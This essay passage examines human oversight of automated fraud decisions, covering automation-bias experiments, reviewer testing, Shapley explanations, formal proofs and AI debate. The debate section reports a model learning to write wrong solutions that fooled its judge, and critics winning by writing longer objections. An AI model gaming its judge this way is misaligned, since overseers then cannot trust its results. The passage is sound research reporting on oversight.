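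His objection to bad systems holds even if reviewers are excellent, because careful checking can't make an unjust use of a program just. The claim that people oversee badly depends more on the setting. Much of his evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and it doesn't show how well a fraud investigator who can make phone calls would perform.

### What an overseer needs

Lisanne Bainbridge saw in 1983 that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, often an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks. The operator then has to step in during rare emergencies with little recent practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced doctors don't usually lose much skill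 within a few months, but an overseer may spend years watching a system that almost never fails.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Most of the EDPS's examples describe organisations that met some of these conditions formally but not in practice.

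Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on benefits from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check each notice. Staff targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many notices went out without a proper check.

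An experiment by the European Commission's research centre suggests that such pressure can work without an explicit order. It involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some worked without AI advice, and others received recommendations from one of two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The researchers found that people were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

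A payment company could easily create the same problem. If approving a fraud counts against a reviewer, but wrongly refusing a customer never appears in her record, she will protect herself by upholding the model's refusals and will correct few of the false positives that the queue exists to catch.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, takes two forms. People overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow its advice even though they could see that it was wrong.

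*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far automation bias affects radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that determine what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

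| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. These radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average.

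The advice was right for 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. If the rates in the table held across those images, the least experienced readers got about 62% right and the most experienced about 71%. On those figures, the least experienced readers would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the most experienced did only about one percentage point better than the advice alone.

The gap between the two columns probably reflects both the harm done by wrong advice and the help given by correct advice. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice presented as a machine's, not how they work with a real product. Radiologists would also soon stop trusting a system that was wrong 30% of the time. But users of a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases have little reason to stay alert, so its rare mistakes may be harder to catch.

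Another experiment found that experience offered more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while the most experienced stayed at 19. Because there were so few readers, this is weak evidence that the AI's mistakes don't mislead experts.

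*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's advice. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, it was usually because they trusted the AI. A reviewer may therefore become more confident in an answer without having looked at the image again.

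Small features of the work also affect how many errors reviewers correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A fraud team that lets reviewers accept a refusal with one click, but makes them write a paragraph to reverse it, should expect them to reverse fewer wrong refusals.

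One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's advice. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), this reduces overreliance, but people like and trust such designs less. It is also difficult in a queue, where the reviewer knows the model flagged a case because the case is there. A company could mix in payments that the model had approved, so that she couldn't assume every case was suspicious, but reviewing them would take some of her time.

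### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

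People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this is a loss of 2.3 points. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

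Two tasks from one of the studies show the pattern. The AI was equally accurate in both, and participants saw its prediction before making the final choice.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The arithmetic of corrections adds another reason. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share h of its wrong decisions but spoils a share f of its right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

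**e × h > (1 − e) × f**

If the system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions removes 50 errors and adds 99, raising the total from 100 to 149. The more accurate the system, the smaller the share of its correct decisions a reviewer can overturn before review adds more errors than it removes. Reviewers can reduce errors much more easily in a queue of flagged payments, where most of the flags are wrong.

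Later work partly confirms the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

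The experiments may underestimate people because most gave them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 included such feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those studies, by about 0.34 on the same scale, though the interval for this difference just includes zero. No study had compared groups with and without feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

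If feedback matters, fraud reviewers are badly placed to learn, because they often find out late or never whether a transaction was fraudulent. Calling the cardholder is one of the few ways to find out the same day.

All these averages also weight every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile if that person prevents rare, very serious mistakes, even if average accuracy falls slightly.

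### What people can add

People are most likely to improve on a model's decisions when they have information it lacks, time to use that information, and real power to overrule the model. Green himself cites an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores reports of child neglect and abuse and staff decide which families to investigate. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault had given some reports the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that looked wrong.

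A fraud model estimates from past payments whether a customer is likely to be buying a ticket to Lima, but an investigator can phone her and ask. This works less well with authorised fraud, where the customer will say she wants the payment to go through. Even then, a bank employee can ask who told her to make it, which the payment record doesn't show.

An investigator who sees only the model's score and the payment record the model used has no such advantage. She has no facts the model lacks, and she is less able to weigh the ones she has. The people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were in a similar position.

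Dividing the work may therefore be better than having a person check the machine's answers. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance.

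### Sending people the right cases

One way to divide the work is to let the system choose which cases a person decides. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The system estimates how well it and a person would each do on a case, and hands the case over only if the person is likely to do enough better to justify a review.

Let M be the model's expected loss on a case, H the person's expected loss and R the cost of the review. The rule is:

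**Send the case to a person when H + R < M.**

This example uses three invented payments. A false decline again costs $10, a missed fraud $100 and a review $2.30. The model blocks a payment when the probability of fraud is above 9.1%. For the first two payments, the reviewer can phone the cardholder, and she is wrong 4% of the time, whether the payment is honest or fraudulent. The third payment has links to a fraud ring, but they are faint and she can't see them in the file. She would miss 70% of such frauds and wrongly refuse 4% of honest customers.

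| Payment | Probability of fraud | Model's decision and expected loss (M) | Person's expected loss (H) | H + R | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer with no history | 20% | Block: $8.00 | $1.12 | $3.42 | $4.58 |
| Regular customer abroad | 5% | Approve: $5.00 | $0.58 | $2.88 | $2.12 |
| Account linked to a ring | 40% | Block: $6.00 | $28.24 | $30.54 | −$24.54 |

For the new customer, blocking an honest payment costs $10, so the model's expected loss is 80% of $10, or $8. The reviewer's expected loss is 20% × 4% × $100 plus 80% × 4% × $10, or $1.12.

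Only the first two payments should go to the reviewer, even though the model is least certain about the third. A company that chose cases for review based only on the model's uncertainty would send the third payment too, and would lose money by reviewing it.

If the reviewer has time for only one case, she should take the new customer, because that review saves the most. With millions of cases, the company can rank them by expected saving and work down the list until the reviewers' time runs out. This has the same effect as raising R until only as many cases qualify as the staff can handle.

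Estimating H is the difficult part. The company needs records of how its reviewers did on similar cases whose true labels it later learned, and it usually has no such records for refused payments. Reviewers also differ, and they make more mistakes when tired. If the system sends them only difficult cases all day, their error rate may rise above the estimate that justified sending those cases.

The method also fails when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in an unusual situation, since it may not detect that the situation is unusual. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so nothing triggered a request for the driver to take over, and the driver died in the crash. In payments, a fraudulent transaction that the model gives a 0.1% chance of being fraud will never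 reach a reviewer by this route, so the company still needs to review a random sample of approved payments.

### Testing the reviewers

A company can test its reviewers as well as its model. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as an example. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. This measures her attention and helps maintain it, because real threats are so rare that she might otherwise stop expecting them.

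A fraud team could likewise plant old payments with known labels in the queue. If a reviewer catches 150 of 200 planted frauds in a year, her recall is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. She should also see 200 planted legitimate payments, or she could get a perfect score by refusing everything. At five minutes per case, a reviewer handles about 21,600 cases a year, so the 400 tests would take less than 2% of her time.

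The planted cases have to look like ordinary work, since reviewers who recognise them will be careful only with those. The company can measure automation bias directly by attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them, as Dratsch and colleagues did. But it can plant only kinds of fraud that somebody has already discovered, so a perfect score doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a new kind.

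Companies can also measure how often reviewers overrule the system, which is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. The EDPS reports that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could mean that the officers rarely thought for themselves, or that the program was usually right.

Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and two reviewers each overrule it 50 times. One corrects all 50 mistakes. The other chooses at random, so she corrects two or three mistakes, spoils about 47 good decisions and leaves about 95 errors in total. Both agree with the system 95% of the time. To tell them apart, the company can use planted cases to measure how often each reviewer overrules the system when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

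Setting a target for how often reviewers overrule the AI would make matters worse, because reviewers can meet it by reversing good decisions. A sudden change in the reversal rate is still worth investigating. If a team that used to reverse 30% of refusals now reverses 5%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the files.

A second reviewer can catch some of what the first one misses. If each independently notices half of the system's mistakes, together they notice three-quarters. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person check the first one's decision and having two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Judging separately keeps the first opinion from swaying the second. But if both reviewers have seen the same wrong suggestion from the machine, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the second review may add cost while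 catching little more.

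## Checking a single result whose reasoning nobody can follow

When a system blocks a customer's payment, she wants to know whether that decision was right. Error rates can't show this, and a reviewer who sees only the payment record and the score may judge no better than the model. The company can instead try to check the decision by using software to explain the score, requiring a proof that a simple program can verify, or using a second model to generate arguments against the first model's result.

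### Dividing a risk score into reasons

Fraud systems often show reviewers short phrases called reason codes, such as "new device" or "foreign shop". Many systems choose the phrases with Shapley values, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the facts about the payment that the model uses, called features, and the winnings are the increase in the risk score.

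The method adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. Because a feature's effect can depend on which others came before it, the method averages over every possible order:

**φᵢ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]**

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, d is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. v(S) is the model's score when it is given only the features in S. For a whole number n, n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i is added to S.

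Suppose the fraud probability is 0.001 when a customer uses a familiar device at a shop in her own country. It rises to 0.01 with a new device, 0.005 with a foreign shop and 0.20 with both. The two features can come in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Credit for the new device | Credit for the foreign shop |
|---|---|---|
| Device first | 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 | 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.190 |
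| Shop first | 0.20 − 0.005 = 0.195 | 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004 |
| Average | 0.102 | 0.097 |

The credits add up to 0.199, the full rise from 0.001 to 0.20. A reviewer would conclude from them that each feature accounts for about half of the rise. But a new device alone adds only 0.009 and a foreign shop alone only 0.004. The credits don't show that the other 0.186, about 93% of the rise, appears only when the two occur together.

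A very different model could produce the same credits. If a new device always added 0.102 and a foreign shop always added 0.097, this payment would again score 0.20. Suppose the customer then uses her new phone at a shop in her own country, and the company blocks payments with a risk above 9.1%, the threshold from the earlier cost calculation. The company would allow the payment under the first model, which puts the risk at 1%, but block it under the second, which puts the risk at 10.3%.

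Some versions of the method also give credit to pairs of features. But a system like Stripe's, with more than 1,000 features, has about 500,000 pairs, far more than anyone could read.

The method also needs a score for a payment with some of its features missing, which most models can't calculate directly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), where XAI means explainable AI, compares eight versions of the method that fill the gaps differently, for example with zeros, averages or values from other payments. Two versions can therefore give different reasons for the same score. An exact calculation would also have to try every possible group of features, and 100 features form about 10^30 groups, so most programs use shortcuts.

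### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations help the people who review payments. Three professional fraud analysts judged 1,300 real payments to an online retailer, all with risk scores in the range where the model was unsure. The researchers chose the sample so that half were fraudulent. The analysts worked first from the payment data alone, then with the risk score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, or from LIME or TreeInterpreter, which divide up the score in other ways. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most.

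The analysts were right most often when they saw no output from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster, but they were then barely more accurate than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the same analysts and retailer in more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, matching the actual rate, and the analysts could refer a case to a senior colleague. The researchers used seven groups of 500 payments. In two groups, the explanations were fake and listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

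An analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, so the researchers also calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a false decline as a loss of 80% of it, partly because some customers would not come back.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
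|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

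In the second study, the score made analysts more accurate and saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from referring fewer cases, because the researchers counted ten minutes for each referral. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down without reducing losses, and random features in the explanations worked about as well as real ones. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

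They also caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone, but only 38% to 41% with a real explanation. Each group contained only about 75 frauds, so chance could explain the drop. Both studies relied on three people who went through the stages in the same order, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations. The studies differ on whether the score itself helps, which shows how much such results depend on the mix of cases.

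The later, much larger test by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, including professional analysts, on real card payments and four public datasets about credit, income and health. None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. With three of the versions, the odds that a reviewer would report greater confidence rose by 49% to 58%. Researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, worked on all three studies, so they had little reason to play down the value of explanations.

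Analysts often dislike the format of Shapley charts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that analysts working with a bank's system for finding money mules (accounts that pass on stolen money) found the charts slow to read and preferred short written summaries. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 specialists in money laundering preferred explanations that traced the path of the money over lists of features. Both papers report the specialists' opinions of the explanations, which don't show whether they made better decisions.

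A well-written explanation can also support a wrong answer. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had an AI agent investigate uncertain cases from a set of simulated payments and write down its reasons. The agent was right in 65.0% of cases, while applying a threshold to the fraud model's score gave the right answer in 71.7%. When the two methods differed, the agent had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason each time.

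Explanations are more useful for finding errors in the data. If the system lists "new device" as a reason and the customer has owned the phone for two years, someone can correct the record without understanding the model. Stripe's engineers look into complaints using a table of the features that raised or lowered a score. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what data-protection experts want from explanations, some participants found Shapley charts confusing or possibly misleading, but one thought customers could use the charts to contest a decision even without understanding them.

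### Why customers seldom hear the reasons

Since 2020 Stripe has shown merchants some of the features behind a refusal, such as how many cards people have used from the same internet address. Customers usually learn only that the payment failed, because any of them might be a thief. In the two-feature example, a thief who learned that the foreign shop had counted against him could try a domestic one from the same device. His fraud probability would fall from 20% to 1%, and the payment would go through. The fraudster in Ant International's example got through on his third attempt, and might have needed only two if he had been given a list of reasons.

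An honest customer could use the same information to fix the problem. Secrecy harms her more than it hinders a professional fraudster, who can work out the rules by trial and error with a hundred stolen cards, while she has one card and no idea what went wrong. A company can reduce this harm by telling her more once she proves who she is. It can also give the full reasons to an independent reviewer, which would help where the law gives her a right to an explanation.

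### Results that come with a proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 are correct by multiplying them. The person checking doesn't need to know where the answer came from or trust whoever found it.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes it possible to check long proofs whose reasoning nobody can follow. The author writes the statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms. People still have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but the kernel is tiny compared with an AI model, and specialists can inspect it.

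OpenAI used this approach on an unusually large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each published result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Many of the results come with Lean proofs.

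Those proofs can take a long time to produce. The model earlier made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and that translating it into formal language and verifying it took another 17.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Any statement about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true, because there are no such numbers. A mistaken assumption in a long definition can make a theorem empty in the same way. Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. In its standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if the author has declared them as natural numbers. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the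 definitions behind it, but can skip the proof.

A proof can also be valid without being new or important. Scientific American reports that, according to experts who read an earlier OpenAI paper, two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

Mathematicians also want proofs they can learn from. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so unclear that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it. With a Lean proof, he could be sure that the result was true but would still have little idea why.

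### The manuscripts without a formal proof

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 main results still depend on ordinary written arguments. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that the company published about half of the results without full verification.

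On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign at a step that mattered. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, 14 of which OpenAI revised. One day is far too short for people to check the rest, so the share withdrawn, 0.4% of the release, isn't an error rate. OpenAI says that results without a formal proof may contain errors and that it will publish corrections as new versions.

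Outside mathematicians have not yet determined whether most of these results are correct. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier set of research problems, OpenAI wrote that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

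Lean can't check OpenAI's account of how it produced the results. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

No one could write a proof of this kind that a payment is fraudulent, because that depends on who was holding the phone. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that the software never blocks a payment with a score below the threshold.

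A customer can also supply something close to a certificate. When she approves a payment in her bank's app, her phone can produce a digital signature that the bank checks almost instantly. A thief without her secret key can't realistically forge it. The signature shows that someone used her key, but a victim of authorised fraud would also produce a valid one. As with a Lean proof, a successful check can confirm less than people wanted to know.

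### Two models argue before a weaker judge

When an answer can't be proved, a second model may still be able to find its weak point. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two equally capable models defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so the judge could pick the right answer even if it couldn't have found that answer itself.

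The newest experiment gives this idea some support when the judges are people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, where a single model argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

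The improvement after the debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right. Guessing would give 46 on average, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Combining several people's answers in a vote that gave confident judges more weight did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not help.

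AI judges had mixed results. After reading the arguments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. With a mix of different models, the pattern reversed.

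Debate may also be useful during training. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. (RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts train another.) The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

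When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and it held up as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But in early tests the critic itself misled the judge by writing longer and longer objections, which won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained this way will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

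In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), how much a critic helped the judge depended on how good the critic was and whether the judge checked its objections. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that balances accepting right answers with rejecting wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference. In those pairs, it was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

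Some of the early success of debate came from debaters helping the judge find evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But in several of these experiments the judge couldn't see the text that the questions were about, and Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage weakened when the judge could read it.

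That could still help with a blocked payment. One model might point out that the same device had tried six cards that morning, and the other might point out that the customer had just booked a hotel in the shop's country. A reviewer could look up both facts in a minute or two. But if the case depends on thousands of weak links between accounts, the debate will end in claims the reviewer can't check, and she may side with whichever model argues better.

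### Whether anyone needs to understand

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people should rely on a result whose reasoning nobody can follow. We can test their arguments on the customer with a new device at a foreign shop, whose payment has a 20% probability of fraud.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead, such as scorecards or short lists of rules. She reasons that an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She also argues that readable models needn't be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts.

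The two-feature model meets Rudin's standard. A reviewer can read its four probabilities, see that the combination is what matters, and ask for the evidence behind the 20%. It is less clear that a readable model could catch as much real fraud. Jesus and colleagues say that simpler models are usually much less accurate. Stripe started with fairly simple models and reports large gains each time it moved to a more complex one, though the results became harder to explain. But neither compares an opaque fraud model with the best readable one that experts could build. On Rudin's argument, it is therefore fair to make the company show how much extra fraud its opaque model catches.

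The philosopher Alex John London replied to such demands the same year with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. They had good reason to use both because the drugs worked in patients. London argues that theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. The experiments with fraud analysts support him, since explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

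The comparison with medicine is weaker for payments, though, because fraud models and thieves' methods keep changing after a test, unlike aspirin. Doctors can also see what happens to patients who take a drug, but a company doesn't learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. London's standard would support blocking the customer only if the company had recently tested the current model and had released some blocked payments to find out how many were honest.

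In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as essentially opaque to people if, given the limits of human minds, they cannot know all the steps that matter to its result. No training or disclosure can remove this kind of opacity. Ant's model seems to be opaque in this way, so the customer probably couldn't follow how it reached 20% even if she had all the files. She can still learn useful things about it, for example by asking the company to run the same payment with a familiar device and see whether the score falls. The fact in dispute isn't opaque, because she knows whether she made the payment and the bank can ask her.

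Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if it is reliable. The evidence they accept for reliability includes tests of the software, checks that small changes don't upset the system's results, its past record and the judgment of experts in the field. They add that what someone should do with a trusted result is a separate ethical question.

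If the model's scores are accurate, the company is justified in believing that the risk is 20%, but not that the customer is a thief, since four out of five people with her score are honest. Given the costs assumed earlier, the company should send a code to her phone instead of refusing the payment.

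## Automatic limits and stops

A fast system can repeat a mistake thousands of times while a person checks a single result. Suppose a company handles 1,000 payments a second and a faulty update makes its model block all of them. Even if a manager notices and stops the model after only ten minutes, it will already have blocked 600,000 payments. The limits on such a system have to act as fast as it does, so people have to set them in advance.

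### Caps on what a system may do

A cap can apply to an amount (the most that one card may spend in an hour), a rate (how many orders a program may send per second) or a share of cases, like Ant International's 0.5% intervention budget. The cap needs to run in software separate from the model. If the company enforces its budget only by choosing a threshold from last week's scores, a broken model that gives every payment a high score will block every payment.

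A simple counter can prevent this. At 1,000 payments a second, a budget of 0.5% allows about 50 blocks in ten seconds, and chance rarely moves that number by more than about 15. The company could set the counter to suspend the model if it blocks more than 100 payments in ten seconds. A model that blocked everything would reach that limit in a tenth of a second. A minimum of, say, 10 blocks in the same period would catch a model that had started approving everything.

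However, the counter doesn't distinguish between a fault and an attack. If a gang suddenly tests thousands of stolen cards, a working model should block far more than usual, and suspending it would help the gang. The system's response to reaching the limit therefore matters as much as the limit itself.

### Staged release and rollback

Most sudden faults come from a change somebody made, so companies often release a new version to a small share of cases first. If the faulty update had reached only 1% of payments, it would have caused 6,000 refusals during the manager's ten minutes instead of 600,000.

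The first stage has to last long enough for faults to appear. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 payments for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. At 1% of traffic, or 10 payments a second, that takes 50 minutes. Missed fraud takes months to show up, which is one reason to start by having a new model score payments without acting on the scores, as Ant did.

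Rollback, or returning to the previous version, can be automatic if the old model is still running and the counter can switch payments back to it. Han and colleagues report that Ant's live experiments monitor approval rates and false declines and support rollback, but don't explain what triggers a rollback. The old model will usually be worse. XGB-Online caught only a quarter as much fraud as Ant's new model, but that is acceptable for an hour while engineers look for the fault.

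### The safe default for a payment

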